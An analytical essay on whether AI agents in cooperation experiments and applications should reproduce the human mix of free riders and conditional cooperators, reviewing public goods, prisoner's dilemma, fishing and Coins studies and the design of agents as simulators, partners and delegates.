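The form's initial entries also affected the share of free riders. Most participants saw empty boxes, but 64 saw a schedule already filled with zeros and another 64 saw one filled with 20s. Participants could freely change these entries. With computers as partners, 30% of those who saw zeros were free riders, compared with one person among those who saw 20s. A benchmark based on the human share of free riders therefore depends partly on how the form was designed.

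### Is it confusion?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, ran the two experiments in which people had to pass a test on the incentives before playing. Once they had passed, the mix of types did differ significantly depending on whether they played with people or computers, and they contributed more when playing with people. The researchers conclude that social preferences play a crucial role when partners are human. They suggest that those who still gave to computers were mainly following a social norm.

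Their critics doubt that the training worked as well as that. Strømland and colleagues point out that in the second experiment 74% of participants still got the 2016 study's comprehension question wrong. The two studies asked different things:

- **The 2024 question:** if the others have given 30 units in total, how much should you give to earn the most?
- **The 2016 question:** does the amount that earns a player the most in a round depend on what the others give?

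Someone who understands the game should answer "nothing" to the first question and "no" to the second. But a person could get the first right and still believe that their contribution influences what others give in the same round, which only the second question would reveal. Strømland and colleagues also cite an experiment in which about 40% of 2,042 people failed a question like the 2024 one despite having passed a quiz.

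Fosgaard and Wengström add that the 2024 experiments had no comparison group with the usual, lighter instructions, so those experiments cannot measure how much confusion the training removed. In their earlier work, the amount of confusion changed when they described the game as taking from a common pool instead of giving to it.

In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues answer that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice for new experiments, but it does not show how many people were confused in the older ones, which supply most of the player-type shares that anyone would use as a benchmark.

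Part of the difficulty is that a computer is not a neutral partner. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated with a computer about as often as with a person, but defected 16% more against a roulette wheel. The researchers attribute this to people treating the computer, unlike the wheel, as something that could learn from their earlier choices. That belief can be reasonable when people don't know how the computer works, but not in the public goods experiments, where the instructions said that the computers chose at random and the game lasted one round.

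Other experiments did find that people treat human and computer partners differently. *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* reports more cooperation with a human partner than with a computer in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Interviews suggest that some participants thought the computer responded at random, although it played tit-for-tat in 80% of rounds. In *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies*, people who had received a placebo used tit-for-tat less often against computers than against humans and cooperated unconditionally more often, perhaps because they saw no point in punishing a machine.

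Misunderstanding probably explains a good part of conditional cooperation in one-shot games with light instructions, and habits or norms probably explain some of the rest. I would not estimate either share, because a person who gives to a computer out of habit fills in the same contribution schedule as one who has misread the rules.

### What would agents be copying?

If the aim is to predict what inexperienced people do in a laboratory, the agents should reproduce people's confusion, along with its other effects. They should contribute almost as much when playing with computers that choose at random as when playing with people, and training should change their behaviour as it changes people's.

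Many agents with built-in social preferences would fail this test. An agent rewarded for other people's payoffs has no reason to give anything to a group of computers. It would behave like the 7%, even if its schedule for human partners exactly matched a typical person's. An agent rewarded only for its own payoff would learn to give nothing to either humans or computers, like the 9%. Neither agent would resemble the 65% who treated both kinds of partner alike.

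Reproducing the human mix is different from treating it as a guide to how agents ought to behave. People who match others' contributions because they think it earns them the most would presumably stop if someone explained the payoffs, so an agent built to match contributions on their behalf would repeat their mistake.

### Making the comparison fair

Agents and people can also behave differently because they are playing different games. The payoffs should match in value as well as in order. Adding 2 to every payoff of a prisoner's dilemma would not change the dilemma or the policy of a fully trained Q-learner. For the aspiration learners of Ezaki and colleagues, however, it would be like lowering the aspiration level from 0.5 to −1.5, which would largely remove the moody pattern. In public goods games, a researcher who changes the group size also has to choose what to hold constant. With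 a return of 0.3 per token, as in the Chinese experiments, full cooperation triples the money of a group of 10 and multiplies that of a group of 100 by 30.

The horizon matters because people who know when the game will end can plan for it. Hausladen and colleagues describe farsighted free riders, who contribute early to keep the others contributing and stop once exploiting them pays. An agent can learn this only if its state includes the round number or a proxy for it. Opening contributions also vary between games of different lengths. The share of people who began by giving at least 90% of their endowment was 12% in 7-round games, 39% in 10-round games, 26% in 20-round games and 43% in 30-round games. There is no steady trend, and the games came from different experiments, so length may not be the cause. Even so, a benchmark taken from the 7-round games would be badly wrong for the 30-round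 ones.

The agent and the people it is compared with also need the same information. People's contributions fell faster when Burton-Chellew and Guérin showed them payoffs that they could have worked out for themselves. A learning agent always receives its payoff, so it is best compared with people who see theirs on the screen. A language model that receives only a list of past contributions is closer to a person who isn't shown payoffs.

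Changing partners altered both the strategies of Q-learners and the player types in human contests, so the matching protocol has to be the same for agents and people. Experience is harder to equate, because a trained agent may have played millions of rounds and a person fifteen. The best available solution is probably to report two human benchmarks, one from people's first games and one from their last, and to say which one the agent is meant to match. The instructions are also part of the benchmark, because people who have passed a test on the payoffs behave differently from people who have not.

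Finally, it matters whether the human players believed their opponents were people or machines. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans, yet cooperated less with them, though only when cooperating less served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting machines.

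*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) reports no such difference. 236 people played a public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot, which the researchers presented as either a human or an AI. Depending on the group, the bot always cooperated, cooperated conditionally or free rode. Cooperation did not differ significantly between the two labels, and depended mainly on what the group had been doing and on people's own earlier choices. But there were only about 13 groups for each combination of label and strategy, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference. The results may also be compatible with those of Karpus and colleagues, because in a mixed group, someone who holds back to exploit the bot also hurts two other people.

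The natural comparison for agents that have trained only with each other is people playing with people. If an agent will deal with the public, the relevant data show how people behave when they know they are facing a machine.

### A model of people

Researchers who want to simulate people have the strongest reason to require the human mix of player types. Van Klingeren filled simulated fishing grounds with agents, matching the proportions of player types she had found in each treatment. She then scored how well they reproduced the fish stock, the players' earnings and two measures of how much they fished, with 1 as a perfect score. In seven of the eight treatments the mixed populations scored between 0.69 and 0.75, while populations made up entirely of cooperators, free riders or random players never scored above 0.44.

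She took the proportions from the data she then tried to reproduce, so this tests fit, not prediction. In the eighth treatment, the Indian one with few conditional cooperators, a population of pure cooperators did better than the mixture, at 0.68 against 0.58. Still, a model with only one type would have fit most of these groups poorly.

The case against holding agents to a measured mix of types is that the mix may shift under the change the researcher wants to study. Suppose someone uses agents to predict what happens if a team of 10 becomes an organisation of 100. Fixing the types at their shares in the small team assumes that those shares will stay the same, when they may not. The model should instead produce the new mix from the new conditions. If the only question is how much people will contribute on average, a simpler model that predicts the average well is good enough.

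### A partner for people

Someone who works with an artificial agent deals with one agent rather than a population. If a company sold agents with the same mix of player types found among European fishing-game players, nearly a quarter of its customers would get a free rider. Experiments on which agents people prefer suggest that those customers would be dissatisfied.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024), in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, trained four deep reinforcement-learning agents to play Coins, a two-player game in which each player is assigned a colour and coins of both colours appear in a small room. Under the standard rules, a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A player therefore scores the most by taking every coin in reach, even though this lowers the pair's combined score.

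Two of the agents tried to maximize only their own score. They collected coins of both colours, so when they played each other their combined score stayed around zero. The other two aimed for an equal division and learned to leave the other player's coins alone. One agent of each kind played normally, and the other made a random move half the time, which made it clumsy.

The three studies had 501 participants. In the first two, 200 people played twelve one-minute games, three with each agent, rated the agents and said which they preferred. In the third, 301 people played one game with one agent and then chose between playing again with the same agent and playing alone. The researchers raised all payoffs by 2 points in the second and third studies, so that nobody could lose points.

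People preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled one. They also rated the prosocial agents as much warmer, with warmth measured by combining ratings of "warm" and "well-intentioned". In the third study, each step up in perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose to play with the agent again. Warmth predicted these choices even after the researchers accounted for the participant's own score in the game. Perceived competence made no significant difference in the third study, and in the first two it counted slightly against an agent.

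These results are a strong argument against giving partners the human mix, but they do not show that the ideal partner cooperates unconditionally. None of the four agents was designed to return cooperation and punish defection, so people could not choose a conditional cooperator. Some participants described the prosocial agents as easy to take coins from. A few felt bad about doing so, but if Karpus and colleagues are right, many people would not. People might like a partner in a one-minute game but exploit it over a month, and they might not trust an agent they like with something important.

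Such a partner still needs to train with a humanlike mix of players, even if its own behaviour should differ from that of many humans. An agent trained only with cooperators will not learn how to respond to a free rider, and one trained among defectors may never learn to cooperate with the many people who would reciprocate.

### A delegate

A delegate should do what the person it acts for, its principal, wants, so its apparent type can be misleading. In a collective-risk game, players will probably lose whatever they have kept if the group misses a shared target. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each, the target is 40, and missing it carries a 90% chance of losing everything. If the other three have given 30, a selfish principal wants the delegate to give the last 10, because keeping 10 for certain is better than a 10% chance of keeping 20. If the others have already given 40, the same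 principal wants it to give nothing. The delegate would look like a cooperator in the first group and a free rider in the second, even though it served its principal faithfully in both.

A group of faithful delegates should reproduce the variety in what their principals want. A large gap between the delegates' mix of player types and the mix in the principals' own play would be a reason to look for a fault. But a matching mix would not show that the delegates are faithful. If two people want to cooperate and two want to free ride, each could get a delegate that does the opposite, and the mix would still match. The proper test compares each delegate with its own principal.

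That test has to account for the difference between what people instruct a delegate to do and what they want. Setting up a delegate in advance is much like filling in a strategy-method schedule, so the same problems are likely to arise. Most people who received a schedule already filled with 20s became conditional cooperators, and none was a free rider towards other people. A company that chose a popular delegate's default settings could therefore shift the whole mix of player types without changing what anyone wanted. If a principal asks the delegate to match others' contributions because they think this earns the most, a good delegate should probably explain the payoffs before it obeys.

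### An agent meant to improve outcomes

If the aim is to help a group cooperate, there is no obvious reason to include free riders. A steady contributor, however, can keep others contributing in the earlier public goods game, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. In a group with one free rider and three people who match the others' previous average, contributions fall by a third every round. If an agent that always gives 10 tokens replaces one of the three matchers, the other two settle at 5 tokens each instead of falling to zero. This is because, when both give x, the average of the others' contributions is (x + 0 + 10) / 3, which equals x when x is 5.

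The fishing experiments support the same conclusion. In the British and Dutch sessions, participants in the treatment where only endowments differed conserved more fish than those in the treatment without any differences, although more of them were free riders. Van Klingeren attributes this partly to the larger share of neutral cooperators in the unequal-endowment treatment. Conditional cooperators fish more when others do, which spreads overfishing, while neutral cooperators keep fishing about the same amount.

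Contributing more than the others leaves the agent with the fewest tokens. In the example, the group's pool receives 20 tokens and returns 8 to each member, so the free rider ends with 28, the two matchers with 23 each and the agent with 18. The group has 92 tokens in total instead of the 80 it would have if nobody had contributed, but the agent has 2 fewer than it would have in that case. A public body might gladly accept that loss, but a private owner who expected a delegate might not, so the same behaviour can succeed for one purpose and fail for another.

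The best argument for some human-style defection is that an agent that always contributes gives free riders no reason to change. A conditional cooperator might give them one, at least in a repeated two-player game, but in a larger group it would also withdraw help from people who had cooperated. To find out which effect is larger, a developer would have to test both kinds of agent in groups with the mix of people the agents are likely to meet, including free riders.
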